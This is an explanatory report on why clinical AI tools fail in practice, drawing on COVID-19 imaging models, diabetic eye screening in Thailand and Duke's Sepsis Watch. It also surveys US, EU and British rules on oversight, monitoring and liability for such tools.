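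An epidemiologist would ask who is missing from the records. Many patients with an infected wound see their family doctor instead of returning to the hospital, so they appear healthy in its data. Patients who live far away are the least likely to return, so the model could learn to associate distance with a lower risk of infection. Surgeons may also give extra antibiotics to the patients they worry about most, which would make the antibiotics look harmful. And if the hospital compares this winter's infections with last summer's, before it had the model, the two groups of patients may have had different operations.

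These roles overlap, and a good statistician might notice most of the problems, but each problem is easy to miss without the right experience.

### COVID-19 models that nobody could use

In 2020 many researchers rushed to build models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, or to predict how ill a patient would become. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers and examined 61 in detail. Reported accuracies for some X-ray models were as high as 99%, but none of the 61 papers described a model fit for clinical use. The same was true of the 62 papers covered in the 2021 journal version.

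The University of Cambridge applied this verdict to more than 300 models in its announcement. That goes too far, because the reviewers had excluded most of those papers for documenting their methods poorly. A poorly documented model may still work, but hospitals should not use it without evidence that it does.

The last column of the table is a judgement about who was best placed to notice each flaw. Roberts and colleagues did not sort the flaws by profession themselves.

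| Flaw | Papers affected | Best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No test on data from a different source | 47 of 61 | Computer scientist |
| Supposedly external test data that included the training data | 1 of 13 with an external test | Computer scientist |
| Sensitivity and specificity given without the threshold used | Most | Clinician |
| Pneumonia images from children aged one to five as the comparison group | 16 of 61 | Radiologist or epidemiologist |
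| High risk of bias in the choice of patients | 45 of 61 | Epidemiologist |
| High risk of bias in how the outcome was determined | 11 of 61 | Epidemiologist |

The overlap between training and test data came from what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". People had merged public image collections and released the results under new names, sometimes without realising that one collection already contained another. A developer could train a model on one collection and test it on another without knowing that the two had images in common.

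The children's images created a different shortcut. The patients with COVID-19 were mostly adults, so a model could score well by telling an adult's chest from a toddler's. A radiologist who looked at a few of the images would probably have noticed this problem.

Radiology staff also know that patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken from the front instead of from behind, so a model may learn to associate the front view with severe disease. In an experiment that Roberts and colleagues cite, software could still identify COVID-19 to some extent after researchers removed the lungs from the images (area under the curve 0.68). The software must have been using something other than the disease, such as differences between the image collections.

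Many papers compared their model with the standard laboratory test for the virus, but also used that test's results as the correct answers. If the test missed an infection that the model detected, the study would count the model as wrong. No accuracy figure from such a study could therefore show that the model was better than the test. Epidemiologists learn to look for this problem in any study of a diagnostic test.

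The University of Cambridge describes a lack of involvement from radiologists and clinicians as a flaw in "many of the studies". Other studies presumably did involve them, but none of the models were usable, so the review can't show whether teams with clinicians did better. The reviewers followed their own advice by having clinicians and non-clinicians work in pairs in four of their five teams.

### Eye screening in Thailand

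An accurate model can still fail because of conditions in the room where it is used. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to report on eye photographs sent by nurses. Google had built a model that detected diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

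The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject unclear ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed their eyes were healthy. The nurses also had to send the images over slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

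An accuracy figure that covers only the images a model accepts leaves out the patients who get no result. If the model gives no result for 20 of 100 patients and is right for 95% of the other 80, 76 patients get a correct answer that day.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the model on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its readings, and specificity was about 95% for both. In total, 2,412 patients (31.5%) received a referral, but this figure combines patients who had eye disease or poor vision with those whose photographs the model could not read. A hospital would have needed a separate count of referrals for unreadable photographs to detect a problem with the lighting.

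Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, is a user experience researcher, a specialist in how people work with technology. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, she describes a remedy that changed the procedure without requiring a better model. Eye specialists began to review each rejected image with the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel but gives no figures.

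Some nurses also hoped that the model's agreement would help them persuade doctors, who they said dismissed their readings of the photographs. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. The accuracy trial did not measure whether the model had this effect. The model's agreement would help when the nurse was right, but it would make a mistake they shared harder to challenge.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

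Duke University Hospital involved its nurses and physicians much earlier. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinicians proposed a sepsis tool in 2015 and then worked on it with statisticians, data scientists and engineers. Because previous alerts for deteriorating patients had worn staff out without improving outcomes, the team decided to send the new ones to rapid response nurses, who would check the patient's record and phone the emergency physician.

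Designers met these nurses repeatedly to revise the application. They dropped a "snooze" function that had hidden patients for 12 hours. After the launch in November 2018, the team found that messages about overdue treatment were going through a senior nurse who managed new arrivals, so they had the rapid response nurse call the patient's own nurse instead. A data scientist working only with records would have had no reason to make these small changes.

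The team chose the emergency department because 68% of sepsis cases at Duke began within 24 hours of arrival there. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that some emergency physicians later called this the wrong place for the tool because they thought about sepsis all the time. Their objection was reasonable in that the place with the most cases is not necessarily where staff miss the most. But their confidence was not entirely justified, since only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in that department in the six months to August 2018 received antibiotics and two recommended tests within three hours.

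One physician also complained in the interviews that a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour after every order for blood cultures. The developers had included clinicians' actions as inputs because this improved the model's performance on past records. The Duke team responded by no longer requiring nurses to call if the physician was already treating the patient or had clearly ruled out sepsis. Researchers later found that the Epic score also relied on clinicians' actions, a weakness that an epidemiologist would check for.

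The nurses were more positive about Sepsis Watch than the physicians were. This may be partly because three of the eight nurses interviewed had helped to develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians, and partly because the nurses made the phone calls that interrupted the physicians.

Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatment steps rose from an average of 28% before the tool's launch to 63% in the months around and after it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the tool, also says that compliance doubled. But the 28% is an average over nearly three years, so it could hide an improvement that had already begun. There was also no comparison group, and the figures measure whether patients received the recommended steps,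 not whether they survived.

*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* mistakenly cites Duke's compliance figures from before the tool's launch as evidence that the tool led to improvements.

### Choosing an alert threshold

No single profession has all the information needed to choose an alert threshold. Suppose a sepsis score runs in an emergency department with 200 visits a day, about the size of Duke's. The computer scientist supplies the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold. Those values are invented for this example, as is the ten minutes a nurse needs for each alert.

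The epidemiologist supplies the number of patients with sepsis. At Duke, 6.5% of adults who came to the emergency department had sepsis at some point in their visit or hospital stay. At that rate, 13 of the 200 would have it.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Positive predictive value | Nurse hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 75% | 11.7 | 46.8 | 20% | 9.7 |
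| Middle | 75% | 90% | 9.8 | 18.7 | 34% | 4.7 |
| High | 50% | 97% | 6.5 | 5.6 | 54% | 2.0 |

The epidemiologist's figures depend on which sepsis cases the hospital wants to detect. About half of Duke's cases began in the emergency department. Counting only those would leave about 7 patients a day and lower the positive predictive value at the middle threshold from 34% to 21%.

Physicians have to decide how many false alerts they would accept to find one more patient with sepsis. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds about 3 more patients a day and adds 13 false alerts, or 4 for each extra patient. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 2 more patients and adds 28 false alerts, or 14 for each extra patient. If the physicians would accept up to 10 false alerts per extra patient, the middle threshold is the best of the three. The nurses can still veto it if they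 don't have the 4.7 hours a day it requires. The hospital then has to hire someone or accept more missed cases.

At Duke, clinical leaders asked for a high positive predictive value, and the team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases, three days after each alert, to check the threshold. On an average day about 7 patients were at high risk and another 14 already met the criteria for sepsis, so the hourly alert limit probably mattered mainly at busy times.

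The people responsible for the patients' care should make the final decision on the threshold, because it means weighing missed illness against staff time and unnecessary treatment. A developer who picks the threshold with the best overall accuracy makes that judgement implicitly. A single threshold also cannot suit every hospital. *It depends* (2024), a design study, includes the threshold among the settings that should vary with the type of clinic, the user's expertise and the patient's circumstances.

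### Do mixed teams build better tools?

These cases make it plausible that mixed teams catch more errors, but none compares a mixed team with any other kind. Sepsis Watch had a mixed team, strong support from hospital leaders and a lot of staff time, and any of these could explain why staff kept using it. FUTURE-AI, a 2025 international guideline for medical AI, recommends involving people from different disciplines throughout a tool's life. This advice is based on expert consensus, which is useful for deciding what to try but does not measure the advice's effect.

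*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, which studied a different model, provides some evidence about nurses' part in using a tool. After two emergency departments introduced the model, in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and compliance with recommended treatment rose by 5.0 points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse reported telling the physician or other provider about a possible case, which happened about 55% of the time. The nurse's message may have helped, but as with the TREWS alerts, the clearest cases may have received quick treatment anyway.

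Simply comparing tools built by mixed teams with other tools would be misleading, because hospitals that can afford mixed teams probably also have better data and more staff to respond to alerts. A fairer test would give many small teams the same records and clinical problem, and randomly assign each team a clinician, an epidemiologist or an extra computer scientist. Independent judges could then test the models on another hospital's patients and count the flaws. Datathons, short events at which teams analyse health data together, would be a convenient place to try this, and Balagopalan and colleagues already recommend them for building international networks. The experiment would not measure how well teams run their models for years on a ward.

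### Costs and common failures

Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly a year's work for four people, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. Duke has since used the same infrastructure for other models, so later projects should cost less. A small hospital could not easily make the initial investment, and Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that institutions without Duke's expertise may face higher costs.

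Consulting clinicians late can waste much of this effort. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a tendency in the field to produce "solutions in search of problems", in which researchers start with an interesting technique and look for medical data to use it on. By the time a nurse sees the result, the developers have chosen what it predicts and which data it needs. They can still easily change the colour of an alert, but changing what it predicts requires new training data and new tests. Early consultation does not guarantee success. Duke's emergency physicians had a representative in the design work but still found the calls disruptive.

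After launch, a model can end up with nobody responsible for it. Sendak and colleagues point out that the engineers who maintain a data source often don't maintain the model that depends on it. When the laboratory renames a test, its own systems keep working, so nobody there has a reason to tell the model's developers. Duke built one web page to monitor the data connections and another to track the model's inputs and outputs. A committee of nurses, physicians and administrators received weekly reports and approved changes to the tool.

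When a hospital buys a model, its own staff have not designed it. The vendor may have employed people from every relevant profession and still know nothing about how a particular hospital's night shift works. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in a health system other than Duke's. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, says that the model performed strongly across systems, which few models do. But another hospital that adopts the software does not get Duke's rapid response nurses or their working relationship with the emergency physicians.

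A hospital that buys a model can still make some of the decisions Duke's team made, such as choosing the threshold, deciding who receives the alerts and naming a person who must act when the data change. This work takes far fewer than 8,000 hours, but it requires a nurse, a physician and someone who understands the hospital's data. The purchase contract also has to let them change the settings.

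## What do regulators require after a tool is in use?

Regulators require less checking once a tool is in use than a hospital might expect. In the United States, device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, but no general rule requires anyone to test whether a clinical model is still accurate. European law requires more of them, although its rules on human oversight of AI do not yet apply to medical devices. Many of the documents cited in this area are non-binding guidance or early proposals.

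| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US law on which decision support is a medical device | Binding since 2016 |
| FDA guidance on how it reads that law | Final (January 2026), not binding |
| US reporting of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Binding |
| US pre-approved change plans | Optional, but a maker that has one must keep to it |
| FDA guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime | Draft since January 2025 |
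| FDA paper on generative AI devices | For discussion only (August 2026) |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices | Enacted, not yet in application |
| British rules on monitoring devices after sale | Binding since June 2025 |

### When decision support counts as a device

FDA's powers over clinical software depend on whether it is a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support that meets four conditions, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces along with FDA's reading of them:

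- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or recommends something to that professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

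FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is listed as final, and its examples show how FDA would categorize several kinds of tool.

| Tool | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polyp detector or mammogram reader | Device | It analyses images |
| Score for a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | A professional weighs it with time to spare |
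| The same score for the next 24 hours | Device | The professional has to act quickly |
| List of possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | It supports the physician's reasoning |

A sepsis alert that predicts deterioration within hours resembles the example in the third row, so the Epic score would be a device. Yet hundreds of hospitals installed it without FDA authorisation. The list of diagnoses in the last row is similar to what ChatGPT gave the physicians in the Pakistani trials, where wrong advice lowered their scores.

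FDA also relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation. In 2022 it wanted more than one option, but it now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Automation bias comes under the fourth condition of the test. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, objects that FDA still supports its concern about this bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but experiments with clinicians now provide much better support for the concern.

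A bigger weakness is that the condition depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible. A maker can meet it by showing reasons and sources, whether or not clinicians use them well. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one. Persuasive citations could therefore help software avoid device regulation while making clinicians more likely to accept its errors. FDA's reporting duties for devices would then not apply to that software.

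### Duties after authorisation

The makers of authorised devices have to investigate complaints, and they must usually report a death or serious injury linked to the device within 30 days. Hospitals have to report too. This system works well for a pump that breaks but poorly for a model that slowly gets worse. If a sepsis score's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% on a ward with 50 septic patients a month, it misses 20 of them instead of 10. Each of the extra ten looks like a patient whose sepsis was hard to spot, so nobody has an obvious malfunction to report.

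A pre-approved change plan, which FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, lets a maker update a device without a new application. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan makes it easier to retrain a model after a dataset shift, but it covers the maker's changes to the software and does not bind a hospital that changes its blood test or record template.

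FDA's draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime could fill part of this gap, although even the final version will only be a recommendation. The agency published the draft in January 2025 and has made finishing it a priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, one group that commented on the draft complained that it "encourages, but does not require, post-market monitoring". The American Medical Association was more positive and urged FDA to finish the guidance, mainly because it would give physicians better information about how a device performs.

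### Two axes of risk for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs (FDA, 2026). According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market at the time used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA describes its document, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

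*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It lists four levels of independence. The examples in the two middle rows below are illustrations added here.

| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Shows a risk score for a future heart attack |
| Directs someone to act | Tells a patient to change a dose today |
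| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares an order that a physician approves |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a throat infection |

The second axis distinguishes between tools that act with the same independence. MedTech Dive reports the paper's comparison of software that prescribes an antibiotic for strep throat with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Both act alone, but a mistake by the second could kill the patient within hours.

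Lenz points out that the scheme resembles the usual way of assessing device risk, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. More independence means less oversight and therefore more likely harm. This reasoning holds only if the oversight works. Suppose software prepares 1,000 orders, of which 50 are wrong. A physician who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 through, and one who glances at each order and catches 10% lets 45 through, yet the scheme would place both arrangements at the third level.

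FDA is considering requiring standard benchmarks before sale, followed by some form of clinical confirmation, which could include a silent trial or a prospective study. After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of outputs and watch for declining performance. Makers would have to evaluate the finished product, even if it runs on another company's LLM. The agency also asks how makers should detect and respond to that company's updates to its model, a problem hospitals already have with their own vendors.

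FDA's most consequential question is whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This exchange makes sense if someone does the monitoring and can withdraw the product. Otherwise it is risky, because the evidence reviewed earlier includes few tested methods for monitoring and no agreed thresholds for withdrawal. Lenz notes that FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

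A formal policy may be years away. According to Covington, FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan two years later, and the main guidance several years after that. FDA does plan to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

### Who should do the monitoring?

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health care providers wanted developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Vaidya (2026) covers their lobbying in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

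In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that without them, two makers could classify similar products differently, and a small difference in classification could bring a much heavier burden. It also wants the assessment to count both the harm of sending patients to a doctor unnecessarily and the harm of failing to send them when they need one.

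The Chamber opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the opposite argument, that patients may need more protection because they know less medicine and are worse at recognising errors. The experiments on clinicians support some extra caution, since inexperienced readers lost the most accuracy in the imaging studies. But the Chamber is right that how a tool is used matters. A physician has a chance to correct the tool's answer if the patient brings it to an appointment next month, but not if it tells the patient to change a dose tonight.

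An earlier FDA request about measuring AI devices in real use had shown the same division. Patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the makers' job, and device companies wanted no new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers argued the existing quality-system rules were enough. The American Hospital Association (AHA) in effect disagreed, saying that device rules do not fully account for bias, invented answers or declining performance.

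Each group has a point, since makers and hospitals each see only part of a tool's performance. But FDA can do little about the hospitals' share of the monitoring, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. RAPS reported that at an earlier meeting on generative AI, some FDA advisers placed responsibility with makers and others with health systems.

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, president of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical devices, announced an FDA contract that might produce better evidence. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI will help develop a way to measure AI devices over time in the hospitals that use them, and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI,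 and has begun to receive them.

Schabacker doubted that a nominal human review protects patients much. A hospital may require a clinician to look at an X-ray that AI has interpreted, but it cannot learn from a quick glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. He also wanted hospitals to decide "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. A physician can ignore one output, but somebody else may have to suspend the tool for a whole unit, and somebody has to decide that it is safe to switch back on. If a nurse finds at 3 a.m. that a score has stopped receiving blood results, and only a committee that meets monthly can suspend it, the hospital has a formal oversight process but cannot use it that night.

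### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls "automation bias". An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

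Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, and suspend its use if it may present a risk. The maker must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 15 covers feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after sale, but a model that developers retrain every year can have the same problem.

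None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the part of the act that applies most of these duties directly.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to actively collect data on how a device performs and to report serious incidents. For devices above the lowest risk class, they must also write a safety report at least every two years. This is more than the United States requires of most devices. However, the regulation was not written to address overreliance, so a maker can report faithfully on a device's accuracy and complaints without measuring how often clinicians follow the device when it is wrong.

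Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers that sell devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor them and report serious incidents, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. In England, a safety standard also requires health service organisations to assess the clinical risks of the software they introduce, with a qualified clinician in charge. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a commission in 2025 to advise on rules for AI in health care. MHRA and FDA officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026 (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

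### Liability and the safest decision for the clinician

In most countries, a court will find a clinician negligent if their care fell below what a reasonable colleague would have provided and the patient suffered harm as a result. The same standard applies when clinicians use software, and neither following the software nor trusting their own judgement is a defence in itself.

| | Output was right | Output was wrong |
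|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Little risk of a claim | Possible claim if a reasonable colleague would have noticed the error |
| Clinician overrode it | Possible claim, with a recorded warning as evidence | Little risk of a claim |

The two risks may not feel equal to a physician with an alert on the screen, even if they look balanced on paper. Suppose she overrides 100 alerts for good reasons, and 5 of the alerts turn out to be correct. For each of those 5, the record shows that she received a warning and did nothing. Had she followed all 100, the other 95 patients would have had unnecessary blood tests or antibiotics, and few of them would have sued. This imbalance may help explain the reluctance, described earlier, to dismiss warnings.

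The AMA, which represents physicians, says that worry about liability also makes some physicians hesitate to adopt AI. It wants the law to limit physicians' liability for AI errors, a position that does not describe current law. If makers bore more of the cost, they would have a stronger reason to keep testing their products, and physicians would have less reason to follow alerts just to protect themselves. Physicians might also check less carefully if somebody else paid for the mistakes. A sensible compromise would hold makers responsible for errors that a clinician had no fair chance to catch, such as a miscalibration visible only across thousands of patients.

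The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts some of the cost of harm to makers. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defect does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker may also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it still controls the software's updates. The directive does not settle how a court should divide blame between the maker of a tool that gave a wrong output and the physician who signed it.

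### Tools that work without a clinician's review

Regulators have authorised a few tools that produce results without a clinician's review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient, without a specialist having to read the images. In the 900-patient study behind the decision, it correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The task is narrow, and an eye specialist sees referred patients before any treatment and can catch false positives, but missed cases may not be reviewed until the next screening.

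Utah went further in January 2026, when it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot runs under a state programme that can relax certain rules for companies testing AI. The system covers about 190 common drugs for patients who already take them, and excludes painkillers that are controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. It passes uncertain cases to a physician, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the system's decisions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may renew drugs in that class on its own.

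That last safeguard is a real but modest test of the system. Even if the physicians found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%. If they see the AI's decision first, automation bias could also lead them to miss errors, which would make the system seem safer than it is. It would be better for them to decide each case before seeing the AI's answer, and for someone to keep auditing a random sample after the 250.

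Federal law excludes decision-support software from device regulation only if it advises a health professional, so the exclusion doesn't cover this arrangement. Whether a renewal system is a device therefore depends on the general legal definition, regardless of whether a state has permitted it to practise.

### Does any rule require the oversight to work?

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the four conditions for effective oversight described near the start: knowledge, free attention, authority and a real opportunity to step in. Article 26 requires competence, training and authority, and Article 14 requires the ability to intervene. Neither requires free attention, unless a court reads it into the word "support" in Article 26. A hospital could train a radiologist and give her full authority to overrule the software, but schedule so many scans that she never has time to do so.

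The American test for decision support covers less, since it doesn't address whether the hospital lets anyone switch the tool off. It concerns whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, which depends on knowledge and, in the urgent decisions that concern FDA, on time.

Neither set of rules requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The FDA comes closer for software that marks medical images, because it often asks makers to compare how well radiologists read images with and without the marks. But these studies usually report average accuracy, which does not reveal overreliance.

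A regulator would not need a new method to obtain the missing figure, the share of a tool's errors that clinicians catch. Before approving a tool that depends on human review, it could require the maker to test clinicians on a set of cases that includes known errors, under realistic time limits. The maker would report the share of errors they caught and the share of correct advice they rejected. With 300 errors in the test, the first figure would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The test would still overstate how well clinicians perform when they are tired on a ward, so hospitals would have to repeat the measurement by auditing real decisions.
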